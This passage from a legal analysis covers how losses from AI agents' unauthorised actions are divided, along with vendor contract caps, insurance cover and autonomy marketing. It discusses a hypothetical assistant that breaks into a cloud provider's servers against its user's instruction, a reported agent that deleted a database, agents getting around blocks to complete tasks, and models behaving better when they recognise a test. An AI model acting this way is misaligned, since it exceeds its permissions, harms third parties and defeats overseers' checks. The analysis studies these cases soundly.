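These products would help a claimant argue that Company Y could have built an approval step outside the model, but they don't prove that such a step would have stopped the break-in. Meta mentions sending emails and making purchases as actions that need the user's consent, and an agent probing a cloud provider's servers does neither. The Sentinel would have to recognise the traffic as an attack, and Meta gives no figures for how often it recognises attacks.

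The fewer choices a product leaves to its user, the smaller the user's share of the blame should be. Someone who installs OpenClaw, connects it to a model and picks its tools has done part of Company Y's job and may be responsible for that part. A Muse user has mostly chosen from preset options. OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, that its safeguards do not remove every risk and that they should monitor the agent. It is reasonable to expect monitoring when the user is sitting in front of the tool, but much less so when the tool runs overnight.

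If Alice had been booking rooms for a company, the company would have been the deployer. It would have decided which documents the assistant could open and whether anyone supervised it at midnight, and it would have been vicariously liable for her carelessness. Keverenge reports that Dots stay switched off in an enterprise account until an administrator enables them, so there would be evidence of the company's decision to use them.

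### Experts, missing safeguards and unlawful goals

A software engineer who uses the same assistant should expect to be judged more strictly than Alice. The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats a person's above-average skill or knowledge as relevant to whether they were careless, and an engineer knows that an instruction in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the assistant will obey it.

Suppose the engineer had switched off an approval step because it was annoying. Z would first have to show that the step would have caught the break-in, which it would not have done if it covered only purchases. If it covered any access to an outside system, the engineer removed the only safeguard that would have prevented the loss, and a court might well assign the engineer a larger share than the vendor. The vendor might still bear part of the loss if its assistant asked for permission every 30 seconds, because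 it could have foreseen that people would turn the requests off and could have kept the most important approvals compulsory.

If Alice had told the assistant to get the document even if it had to break in, it would have been following her instructions, and a court could look to her intention. She would be liable for a deliberate wrong, not just for carelessness. Y's terms also prohibited illegal uses. But some users will always ask for illegal things, and IMDA's list of reasonable measures for a model developer includes guardrails against illegal activity. A developer whose model broke into servers for anyone who asked might therefore still owe Z compensation, though it would have a good case for recovering all of it from Alice.

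Many instructions fall in between. "Get me into that class whatever it takes" is careless, but nobody would expect a human assistant to read it as permission to commit a crime. The user's goal is lawful, and the agent chose the unlawful means. A court should treat the user's instruction as ordinary carelessness at most.

### Who can prove what happened

Z knows that somebody broke in, and its server logs may show when and from where. It does not know what Alice typed, whether the assistant asked for approval, or what Y's system prompt contained. Z needs to get those records from the people it is suing. Y probably has the prompt and a list of the assistant's steps, the model developer may have the requests that reached the model, and Alice has her conversation.

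How the loss is divided depends mostly on facts that a log made at the time can establish. The log can show that Alice's rule was in the conversation, that no approval request went out, and which credentials the assistant used. Without it, Y could suggest that Alice had clicked "approve" and forgotten, and she would have little except her memory to rebut that.

Who holds the log depends on the product. OpenClaw can run on the user's own computer, as Yue's did, so the user may have the only copy. Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud and shows its user an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Meta intends to offer a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. This would protect the user's privacy, but Meta could not give a court the contents, and the user, who may be a defendant, would control the evidence.

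IMDA's group doubted that a court could rely on the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that Alice's assistant produced, even though it appears to show directly that her instruction was clear and that the model overrode it. The group reasoned that such text is not a trace of the calculations that produced the action and may omit steps that mattered. It cited research on both sides, including *Chain-of-Thought is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) and work by the evaluation group METR arguing that the reasoning can still be highly informative.

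The assistant's reasoning is at least better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the assistant wrote it before the act and not in reply to an accusing question. A sensible court would still treat the reasoning as a lead to check against the log rather than as testimony about a state of mind.

Running the task again is a better way to find out whether the instruction mattered. Suppose an expert runs the same assistant 200 times on an imitation of Z's servers, half with Alice's rule and half without it. If it breaks in 30 times out of 100 with the rule and 32 times without it, the rule made almost no difference, and the model and the missing block look like the problem. If it breaks in twice with the rule and 32 times without it, a user who left the rule out bears more responsibility. The experiment measures a tendency, not what happened on the night in question, and the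 model may behave better if it recognises a test. It also requires the same version of the model, the same prompt and the same tools, so a claimant should ask for an order to preserve them before the vendor updates the product.

Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how serious these problems are. Some thought courts could manage, as they have with other complicated machinery. Others thought agents were much harder to deal with. An expert can read ordinary code, but to find a fault in a trained model they might have to examine the quantity and quality of its training data, and nobody can say exactly how much data is enough. The second view seems right that the model is hard to explain but too pessimistic about winning a case, since Z can prove that Y omitted an obvious safeguard without explaining why the model did what it did. The group suggested duties to keep records and presumptions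 in the claimant's favour. The EU has adopted such presumptions for defective products.

### From fault to percentages

Every omission in Alice's case may pass the usual test of causation. The break-in would not have happened if Y had enforced an approval step, and it might not have happened if the developer had trained the model better. Causation therefore helps to establish who has to pay, but not how much each party should pay.

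English and Singaporean statutes require judges to divide responsibility as they find "just and equitable". In practice, judges compare how badly each party behaved and how much its behaviour contributed to the damage. They have no formula, and no published judgment seems to have divided a loss among the vendor, deployer and user of an AI agent, so any percentages are guesses.

A victim whose carelessness made its loss worse can recover less, even if it did not cause the accident. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal suggested reducing damages by 25% for someone who had not worn a seat belt if the belt would have prevented the injury altogether, and by 15% if it would have made the injury considerably less severe. A company without a separate backup is in much the same position, because it did not cause the deletion but made the consequences worse.

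Suppose the break-in cost Z $100,000. Only the extra downtime counts, not the maintenance that Z had already planned. To give everyone some fault, the story needs two changes. Z had left a known security flaw open for a month, and Alice had ignored a notice a week earlier that the assistant had entered another website without asking. The court then finds these shares:

- Company Y, the vendor: 50%, or $50,000
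- The model developer: 30%, or $30,000
- Alice: 5%, or $5,000
- Z's own fault: 15%, or $15,000, which Z has to bear itself

Z can recover $85,000. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1988), the House of Lords held that a court should first compare the victim's fault with that of the defendants taken together, and then divide the rest of the loss among the defendants. Two cars had hit a pedestrian who walked onto a crossing against the lights. The trial judge found all three people equally to blame and awarded the pedestrian two-thirds of his loss, but the Lords put his share of the fault at half.

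Under joint and several liability, Z can collect the whole $85,000 from any one of the three defendants. It would probably choose Y or the developer, since Alice is unlikely to have the money. If Y pays, it can bring a contribution claim to recover the others' shares, $30,000 from the developer and $5,000 from Alice, which would leave Y paying its own $50,000. Y's terms of use may try to shift more of the loss to Alice by contract. IMDA's group feared that contribution proceedings over agents would be slow because the evidence is so technical, though the delay would not affect Z once it had been paid.

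The choice of rule matters most when one defendant cannot pay. The table shows what Z would receive if Y became insolvent and had no insurance.

| Rule | Z recovers if Y can pay | Z recovers if Y is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $85,000 | $35,000 |
| The court spreads Y's share over everyone at fault, including Z | $85,000 | $70,000 |
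| Any fault by the victim bars the claim | $0 | $0 |

English and Singaporean courts generally apply joint and several liability when several careless parties cause the same damage. California does too for economic losses such as Z's. In Florida, each defendant in a negligence case pays only its own share. Texas makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share is greater than 50%, so Y, at exactly 50%, would owe only its own share. The $70,000 result follows a model law that American drafters proposed in 1977. It divides Y's unpaid $50,000 among the other parties in proportion to their shares of 30%, 5% and 15%, so Z absorbs 15/50 of it, or $15,000. Virginia and Maryland are among the few places where a slightly careless victim still recovers nothing.

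Joint and several liability protects Z, but the developer and Alice must then cover the bankrupt company's $50,000. If they split the $85,000 in proportion to their shares, 30 to 5, the developer pays about $72,857 and Alice about $12,143. What Alice owes has more than doubled because a company she did not control went bankrupt. If the developer is also out of reach, perhaps because it is abroad and ignores the judgment, Z could pursue her for all $85,000. A finding that a user was 5% at fault can therefore leave her owing far more than 5% of the loss, so a court that wants to protect people like Alice should think hard before finding any fault.

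The loss would be divided differently if the customers whose files leaked sued, because Z would be one of the defendants. Suppose a customer who had done nothing wrong lost $10,000 to identity theft. Z's fault would not reduce the customer's damages, and under joint and several liability the customer could collect the full $10,000 from Z alone. Z would then have to pursue Y, the developer and Alice for the other 85%, or $8,500, and would bear whatever they could not pay.

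## What do contracts and insurance do to the division?

After a court has divided a loss by fault, a contract can change who pays, but only among those who agreed to it. Vendors' standard terms usually make the customer responsible for what the agent does and limit what the customer can recover. Insurance may cover the customer's share, though many policies are unclear about whether they cover an AI agent's mistakes.

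### What the standard terms say

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of Dots and similar agent features responsible for deciding what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and for what it does "on your behalf". Users must also supervise the agent as closely as the task's possible consequences require, monitor their accounts and take payment errors to their bank. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but the bank may not help, because it could point out that the user gave the agent the card.

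The words "on your behalf" leave room for argument. If a user told a Dot to ask first and it broke into a server anyway, she could say that it was no longer acting for her. OpenAI could answer that the Dot was still pursuing her goal. Anthropic's consumer terms leave less room for argument because they make the user responsible for "all Actions". Those terms also apply to individuals who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through a personal subscription.

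Businesses agree to different terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, gives 17 June 2025 as the effective date of Anthropic's terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for use | The customer, for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review outputs | The customer, for all activity under its account and all use of outputs |
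| Warranty of quality | None. The service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects. Otherwise "as is" |
| Losses excluded | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's bills |
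| What the vendor indemnifies | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the customer indemnifies | Claims related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its content, the applications it builds or use in breach of the agreement |

OpenAI's warranty could be valuable. If its documentation promised that an agent would ask before deleting files and the agent didn't ask, the customer could sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness. But a vendor can hedge in its documentation, as Cursor does when it calls a safeguard "best-effort". OpenAI also accepts no liability for beta services, and companies often launch new agent features as previews.

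An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability to a third party. With some exceptions, both companies promise to defend a customer accused of copyright infringement over code the model wrote, but neither makes the same promise for an agent that deletes a stranger's database. One possible reason is that the developer chose the training data, so it can judge the copyright risk for all its customers at once. The damage an agent can do, however, depends much more on each customer's systems.

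### How a cap works

If a customer pays $12,000 a year for an agent that causes a $500,000 loss, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, the customer can recover at most $12,000 and bears the other $488,000. The cap depends on the subscription price, not on how much damage the agent can do. A customer that signed up two months before the loss, and had paid only $2,000, could recover at most $2,000.

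The customer may not get that much, because both agreements also exclude indirect losses. If $495,000 of the loss was missed sales and $5,000 was the cost of repairs, the customer could recover only the $5,000. A deleted database is harder to classify. Anthropic's agreement excludes lost data as an example of indirect loss, so a customer could argue that the cost of restoring its own files is direct.

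Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, even when the loss was foreseeable. OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under the agreement", so a customer has a somewhat better argument that it does not cover a negligence claim. The cap also does not apply to gross negligence, which in California means an extreme departure from ordinary care. ConductAtlas records the same exception in OpenAI's Business Terms of 1 January 2026. A vendor might be grossly negligent if it ignored repeated reports of its agent deleting live data, but probably not if it only chose a poor default setting.

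Such caps are common. The model developer Cohere also limits its liability to twelve months' fees. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts cap clauses on 285 of 352 platforms, or 81%. The count is automated and includes ordinary businesses such as the retailer Target, so it is weak evidence about AI contracts. It also does not show how high the caps are or how often large customers negotiate better ones.

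### What the terms do to Alice's case

In the earlier example, a court divided a $100,000 loss by fault among Company Y, the model developer, Alice and cloud provider Z. If the developer had sold its model to Y on OpenAI's terms, Y would have promised to indemnify the developer against claims related to applications Y built, including the assistant. If Z collected its money from the developer, the developer could then ask Y to repay all of it, including the developer's own $30,000 share. The cap would not protect Y, because it does not apply to indemnities.

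If a court also enforced Y's terms of use against Alice, Y could pass the whole bill to her.

| Who bears the loss | By fault alone | With the developer's terms | With Y's terms too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Company Y | $50,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Alice | $5,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 |
| Z | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Z's share stays the same because Z agreed to none of these contracts. It can still collect $85,000 if the defendant it chooses can pay.

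Courts may not enforce the terms to this extent. They are often reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own negligence, and OpenAI's clause does not mention OpenAI's negligence. Y might therefore not have to pay the developer's $30,000. Alice has stronger protection if Singapore law applies. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can make a consumer indemnify it for its own negligence only if the term is reasonable, and the business must prove that it is. A term that makes a consumer pay $85,000 for a break-in she tried to prevent would be very hard to defend as reasonable.

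### Laws that limit the terms

Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act derives from a British act of the same name. Under both, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can limit liability for other losses in its standard terms only if the limit is reasonable. Courts consider the parties' bargaining strength and, if the limit is a fixed sum, the business's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. A vendor that could not insure against its agent's mistakes would therefore have a better case for a low cap. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now protects British consumers separately.

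Business customers may find it hard to use these laws. Anthropic's terms apply Irish law to customers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and Californian law to everyone else, so a company in Singapore might be unable to rely on Singapore's act. Under Californian law, a company cannot use a contract to limit damages for wilful injury to another's person or property, as the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). This rule would rarely help when an agent deletes a database, because the vendor has usually been careless at worst.

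Both agreements also require arbitration, so a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court. Anthropic's specifies San Francisco or Dublin and rules out class actions. Arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential and do not bind later tribunals, so one customer's successful challenge to a cap would not set a precedent for other customers.

A better contract is often the most effective protection, for those who can get one. A large bank can ask for a higher liability cap or a separate limit for lost data, while a small firm usually clicks to accept the standard terms. IMDA's working group gave the example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. That company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within a week. The group also recognised that stronger parties could use such rights against weaker ones, for instance by reserving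 the power to cancel any deal their agent had made.

### Whether a low cap is fair

The best argument for liability caps is that customers differ greatly in how much they can lose, and each knows its own systems better than the vendor does. Suppose, with invented figures, that every customer has a one-in-1,000 chance a year of a serious deletion. A small design studio that would lose $20,000 has an expected loss of $20 a year, while a bank that would lose $50 million has an expected loss of $50,000. If both paid $12,000 a year, a vendor that accepted full liability would on average lose money on the bank. The vendor would have to turn the bank away, inspect the bank's systems and charge it more, or raise the price for everyone.

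This argument justifies a cap, but not such a low one. In this example, covering the first $50,000 of every customer's loss would cost the vendor at most $50 per customer a year. That would protect the studio completely and leave the bank to insure itself.

The main objection, which worried IMDA's group, is that every company in the chain can use the same terms and leave the loss with the user. The group asked whether disclaimers should have a limit, since a vendor could otherwise avoid responsibility for a bad outcome by warning that it was possible. It wanted vendors at least to explain an agent's capabilities and limitations in language that users understand. Such explanations would help people choose a product but would not compensate them for a loss.

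### Where an agent's mistake fits in an insurance policy

Insurance does not change who is liable, but it often determines whether the victim gets paid. *Old policies for new technology*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that many businesses rely on a combination of cyber, technology errors, directors' liability and general liability policies. None of these was designed for AI, and cover varies from policy to policy.

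Cyber insurance is the obvious cover for a break-in or a deletion, but most policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report. An agent can cause a loss using access that the firm deliberately gave it. PocketOS's insurer, for example, could argue that there was no unauthorised access because the agent used a valid token that PocketOS had created. PocketOS could reply that the agent had no authority to use the token that way. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, which would avoid this dispute.

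Other mistakes fall under other types of insurance. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* classes an agent that leaks its login details as a cyber risk. Bad professional advice from an agent to a client would most naturally fall under professional liability cover. The standard American general liability form covers injury and damage to tangible property, and it has long stated that electronic data is not tangible, so it would not have paid for a deleted database even before AI agents existed.

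The terms that customers sign also affect their insurance. An insurer that pays a customer's claim normally takes over the customer's right to sue the vendor, subject to any cap the customer accepted. In the $500,000 example, the insurer could recover no more than $12,000. Many liability policies also exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by contract, so Company Y might be uninsured for the developer's $30,000 share.

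### The exclusions introduced in 2026

Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They allow insurers to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* reports that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader.

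These exclusions make little difference to a company like PocketOS, since general liability policies did not cover its data anyway. They matter more if an agent running a building's heating injures a tenant, or another publishes an advertisement that defames a competitor.

The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI. Read literally, it could exclude a dispute over a letter that an employee drafted with a chatbot. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* notes that courts have not settled how broadly such exclusions apply. American courts usually interpret an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that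 wrote it.

Cyber insurers have mostly been more accommodating. Claims Journal found that they were generally clarifying existing wording rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for instance, says its policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. PYMNTS reports that insurers are also moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies. The two reports are compatible because an insurer can keep covering a risk while lowering the maximum payout.

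Claims Journal also describes two exclusions under discussion. One would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The other concerns a single model that causes losses at many firms at once.

Shared models worry insurers because one fault can cause losses at many firms at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss. It expects ten claims a year, or $5 million. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 claims will occur less than once in 500 years. If instead all the firms use the same model, and their only risk is a 1% yearly chance of a faulty update that hits every one of them, the expected cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer owes $500 million in a year when the update fails. Premiums that would comfortably cover independent losses could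 therefore leave the insurer bankrupt.

### How large the claims could be

Many insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which the industry calls silent cover. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports that Sonal Madhok, an analyst, and Anat Lior, a law professor, expect policies to address AI explicitly soon, as they came to do with cybercrime.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report estimated that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI, and said these risks were "largely unpriced". AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if people believe ordinary policies are inadequate, and some industry figures call such warnings overblown.

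Evidence of actual losses is limited. Insurance Business cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had suffered losses linked to AI. This shows that losses occur, but not how many or how large they are. One professional may have hundreds of clients, and "linked to AI" could include a fraudster's fake video as well as an agent's mistake.

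The broker Lockton has nevertheless warned of changes in how insurers underwrite and price autonomous transactions, because human safeguards are becoming less effective, Snape (2026) reported in November in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*.

The largest developers have also had trouble getting full cover. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), again citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Their most pressing cases at the time were about copyright and a teenager's suicide, not unauthorised actions. But a victim who wins a large judgment against a developer may have to collect it from the developer's own funds rather than from an insurer.

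### Policies sold for AI errors

Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL among the providers of cover for specific AI risks, including false outputs, intellectual property claims and models that perform worse than expected. The policy's definition of poor performance matters to a buyer worried about unauthorised actions, because an agent that completes 99.9% of its tasks correctly may meet the agreed performance level and still delete a database during one of the others.

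AIUC links its insurance to a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reports that the standard combines existing frameworks, including one from the US standards agency NIST, with safeguards that an auditor can check. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer much larger AI cover, with limits in the billions, by 2030, but only if the industry works together on tasks such as collecting incident data and modelling catastrophes. The report finds that agents' capabilities currently seem to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

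### Whether insurers are setting a standard of care

Insurers are starting to influence what careful firms do, but they are not yet setting a general standard of care. If AIUC is roughly right that 90% of the exposure is silent, most insurers covering AI risks have not priced them, let alone required particular precautions. Insurers also have little claims history for judging which precautions work.

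Insurers have set standards before. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products, began with insurers' support in the 1890s. More recently, many cyber insurers have made multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) a near-requirement for cover. For AI agents, they might require separate backups, narrow permissions and approval for deletions.

A deployer that does not follow such requirements can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. If a firm tells its insurer that a person approves every deletion, then switches off the approvals because they are slow, it could face the same argument after its agent deletes a database.

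A court could treat an insurer's requirements as evidence of reasonable care, as it can with industry guidance, but it should not assume that a firm that met them was careful. An insurer mainly wants to prevent losses it would have to pay for, so if a policy covers only the deployer's own data, the insurer has little reason to require precautions that protect strangers.

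## Does selling an agent as autonomous add to the vendor's responsibility?

The standard terms for AI agents make customers responsible for supervising the agents, yet vendors often sell them by claiming they need very little supervision. A specific claim of this kind can add to the vendor's responsibility if it is false and the customer relied on it. It may also help the customer recover more than a liability cap would otherwise allow. Vague slogans about autonomy rarely add to the vendor's responsibility.

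### What vendors promise and what they warn

Oracle sells software that large companies use to run their finances, staffing and sales. Its product page *Customers who achieve business outcomes with AI built into Fusion Applications* advertises teams of agents that "own and drive" a complete business outcome. In a press release of 14 July 2026, Oracle executive Chris Leone described a move towards systems that "actively drive and execute outcomes".

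Oracle is more careful when it describes individual products. It says its Sales Command Center "can help" sales managers by monitoring accounts and recommending next steps, which leaves the decision with a person. Someone who read only the slogan would expect far more autonomy than this description supports. Wilkinson (2026), in *Oracle’s Fusion Agentic Applications Push Enterprise AI Past Copilots*, reports that at the March launch Oracle also presented the agents as having human oversight built in.

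Other vendors have similar gaps. By Crane's account, Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, yet it calls one of its main safeguards "best-effort". OpenAI's Dots work in the background, but OpenAI still tells users in its terms to supervise them. Meta's promise that the Sentinel approves everything Muse sends to the internet is much more precise, since a single unapproved email would disprove it. It is hard to say what would disprove "own and drive".

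Testing a promise of autonomy requires measuring both how often the agent finishes its work and how often it stays within its instructions. A high completion rate can hide frequent breaches of instructions, because an agent that gets around a block to finish a task still counts as having finished it. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step process without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99^50).

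The UK AI Security Institute's replay and the reliability findings in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* give some reason to doubt vendors' broadest promises, but neither proves that a particular vendor's claim is false. OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident that how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the prompt and software around it. A claimant would therefore need tests of the product it bought.

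### How a sales claim can bind the seller

An express warranty is a promise about a product that becomes part of the deal. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, a seller can give one without using the word "warranty" or intending to. If Meta's promise about the Sentinel qualified, a customer harmed by an unapproved email would have to prove the promise, the email and the loss, but not that Meta was careless. The customer might still lose, because courts have disagreed about whether online software counts as goods. Business contracts also often contain an entire-agreement clause, under which earlier sales promises don't count unless they appear in the written contract.

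Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to enter a contract. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, the seller has to pay damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A vendor that advertised an agent as safe to run unsupervised, without testing it that way, would find this very hard to prove.

Sellers face the greatest liability when they lie. In *BSkyB v HP Enterprise Services* (2010), the broadcaster Sky had hired the technology company EDS to build a customer-service system. EDS had claimed to have properly worked out how long the job would take, but it had not, and the High Court found that a senior manager had lied. The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, but the cap did not cover fraud, and the case settled for £318 million.

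In the United States, a fraud claim can also avoid the economic loss rule, which normally bars tort claims for purely financial harm. California's Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004) because a supplier had given a helicopter maker false certificates for clutch parts. A company in PocketOS's position could use this exception only if it proved that the vendor was not just over-optimistic, but knew that what it said about its product was false or said it recklessly.

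Deception is easier to prove under consumer-protection law. Federal law treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company didn't mean to mislead them. Only the FTC can enforce that rule, but most states have similar laws that buyers can sue under.

Advertising can also affect whether a product's design is defective, because it shapes what an ordinary consumer expects. In *Leichtamer v. American Motors* (1981), a case about a fatal Jeep rollover on a steep off-road course, the Ohio Supreme Court treated the company's advertising of off-road driving as evidence of what buyers expected. By the same reasoning, an agent advertised as safe to leave running unattended overnight should have to meet a higher standard than the same agent sold as a drafting assistant.

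The EU's new product liability directive requires courts to consider how a vendor presented its product. Its recitals add that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If an agent only falls short of expectations, consumers can turn to a separate 2019 directive on digital content and services. It requires software to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the seller's advertising into account. The usual remedy is a repair, a price reduction or a refund, which would do little to compensate someone whose agent had deleted years of work.

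### Air AI and "zero management"

Air AI, based in Phoenix, sold small businesses an AI agent that made sales calls. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company claimed that the agent could talk for up to 40 minutes, act across more than 5,000 applications and do a full-time employee's job "without having to be trained, managed or motivated". It also claimed, on a slide in a marketing video, that the agent "requires zero management". The law firm DLA Piper's *FTC’s latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggests that this may be the first consumer-protection case over the marketing of AI agents.

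The FTC alleged that Air AI's agent often could not place calls, book appointments or write down an email address. Buyers had to script an answer to every likely question. One buyer spent months building a test agent to describe floor plans for a construction company. It hung up on people, read out parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, and invented answers to questions he had not scripted. The FTC estimated that the company had taken roughly $19 million from buyers, and it also made them false promises about income and refunds.

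In March 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement that would suspend most of an $18 million judgment because the defendants could not pay. They would pay $50,000, about 26 cents for every $100 the FTC says buyers lost, and be banned from selling business opportunities again. A payment that small does not compensate the buyers, though the ban may still deter others.

The case provides little direct guidance on unauthorised actions. The parties settled, so no court decided whether "zero management" was deceptive, and most of the alleged failures involved an agent that did too little. The exception is the allegation that it invented answers. An agent that makes up answers on a sales call could offer a price or delivery date that the business never approved, and a buyer who believed the agent needed no management would not be listening to the call.

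### What the FTC still pursues after Rytr

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, the subject of Ferguson's 2024 dissent. It had accused the company of giving others the means to deceive people with fake reviews. In FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission accepted that a company can break the law this way in at least three situations:

- It supplies a seller with deceptive marketing material.
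- It sells something inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law.

The FTC concluded that it had alleged none of these in its complaint. Rytr's tool could also draft honest reviews, and the FTC had not alleged that anyone had published a fake one. Ferguson had compared the original theory to blaming the makers of pencils and printers for false advertisements.

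The reversal protects a vendor whose customer misuses a general-purpose agent, but not one that exaggerates what its agent can do, because the commission said it would continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities. Vendors that sell through resellers also remain at risk, because a vendor that gives its resellers a brochure containing false claims has supplied them with deceptive marketing material. Air AI, for example, charged up to $100,000 for a licence to resell its agent.

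The FTC brought a case of that kind in May 2026 against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. It alleged that they had sold small businesses an AI tool called "Active Listening", which supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. According to the complaints, the tool did not exist, and customers received email lists sold at a markup. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that the two smaller firms had allegedly written misleading material for Cox to use. The FTC finalised the orders on 27 August, requiring the three companies to pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026).

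The Active Listening case matters to companies that buy AI agents, even though the product was not an agent, because the FTC treated the business customers as deceived consumers. According to DLA Piper, seven of the FTC's last eight cases over false or exaggerated AI claims involved marketing to businesses.

A commentary on Mondaq, however, argues that the FTC has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do. Both may be right, since many of the cases DLA Piper counts involve companies that used AI to sell coaching or marketing services. A large vendor that has a working agent but exaggerates in its slogan probably won't face FTC action until something goes wrong. After an incident, its earlier assurances can be used as evidence, as OpenAI's were in California's deception claim.

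### Slogans and warnings as a defence

A vendor accused of overselling can argue that its words were puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted this defence for the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." on its own, but held that the slogan became a misleading claim of fact when Papa John's ran it beside comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the claim influenced customers.

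On that approach, Oracle's "own and drive" looks like puffery on its own, but less so beside a figure for how much work the agents complete. "Requires zero management" is closer to a factual claim, because a buyer can test it in a week. A percentage is plainly a factual claim. The company Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the law firm Benesch, the FTC put the true figure at 53%.

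The audience matters too. Oracle's customers often have advisers who test software before buying it, so a court would expect them to ignore a slogan. Air AI allegedly sold its product to people starting their first business, some of whom borrowed to pay for it.

Vendors also cite their warnings as a defence, which is fair when the warning is next to the claim and makes it more precise, as in Oracle's description of the Sales Command Center. If courts gave no credit for such warnings, vendors would have less reason to include them.

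A warning that contradicts the claim deserves much less weight. Under FTC policy, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a disclaimer generally has no effect if a court cannot reasonably reconcile it with an express warranty, although an entire-agreement clause may exclude a promise made before the contract. A vendor that advertised "zero management" and then required constant monitoring in its terms would have a poor defence against the FTC, and a somewhat better one against a business that had signed the contract.

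### Whether trusting the claim excuses light supervision

Courts have considered this question more often for cars than for AI agents. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

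McGee admitted that he had been distracted. According to the law firm WSHB, the plaintiffs still blamed Tesla because drivers could turn Autopilot on where Tesla had not designed it to work, the car did too little to check that they were paying attention, and Tesla's marketing had given a false impression of autonomy. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault.

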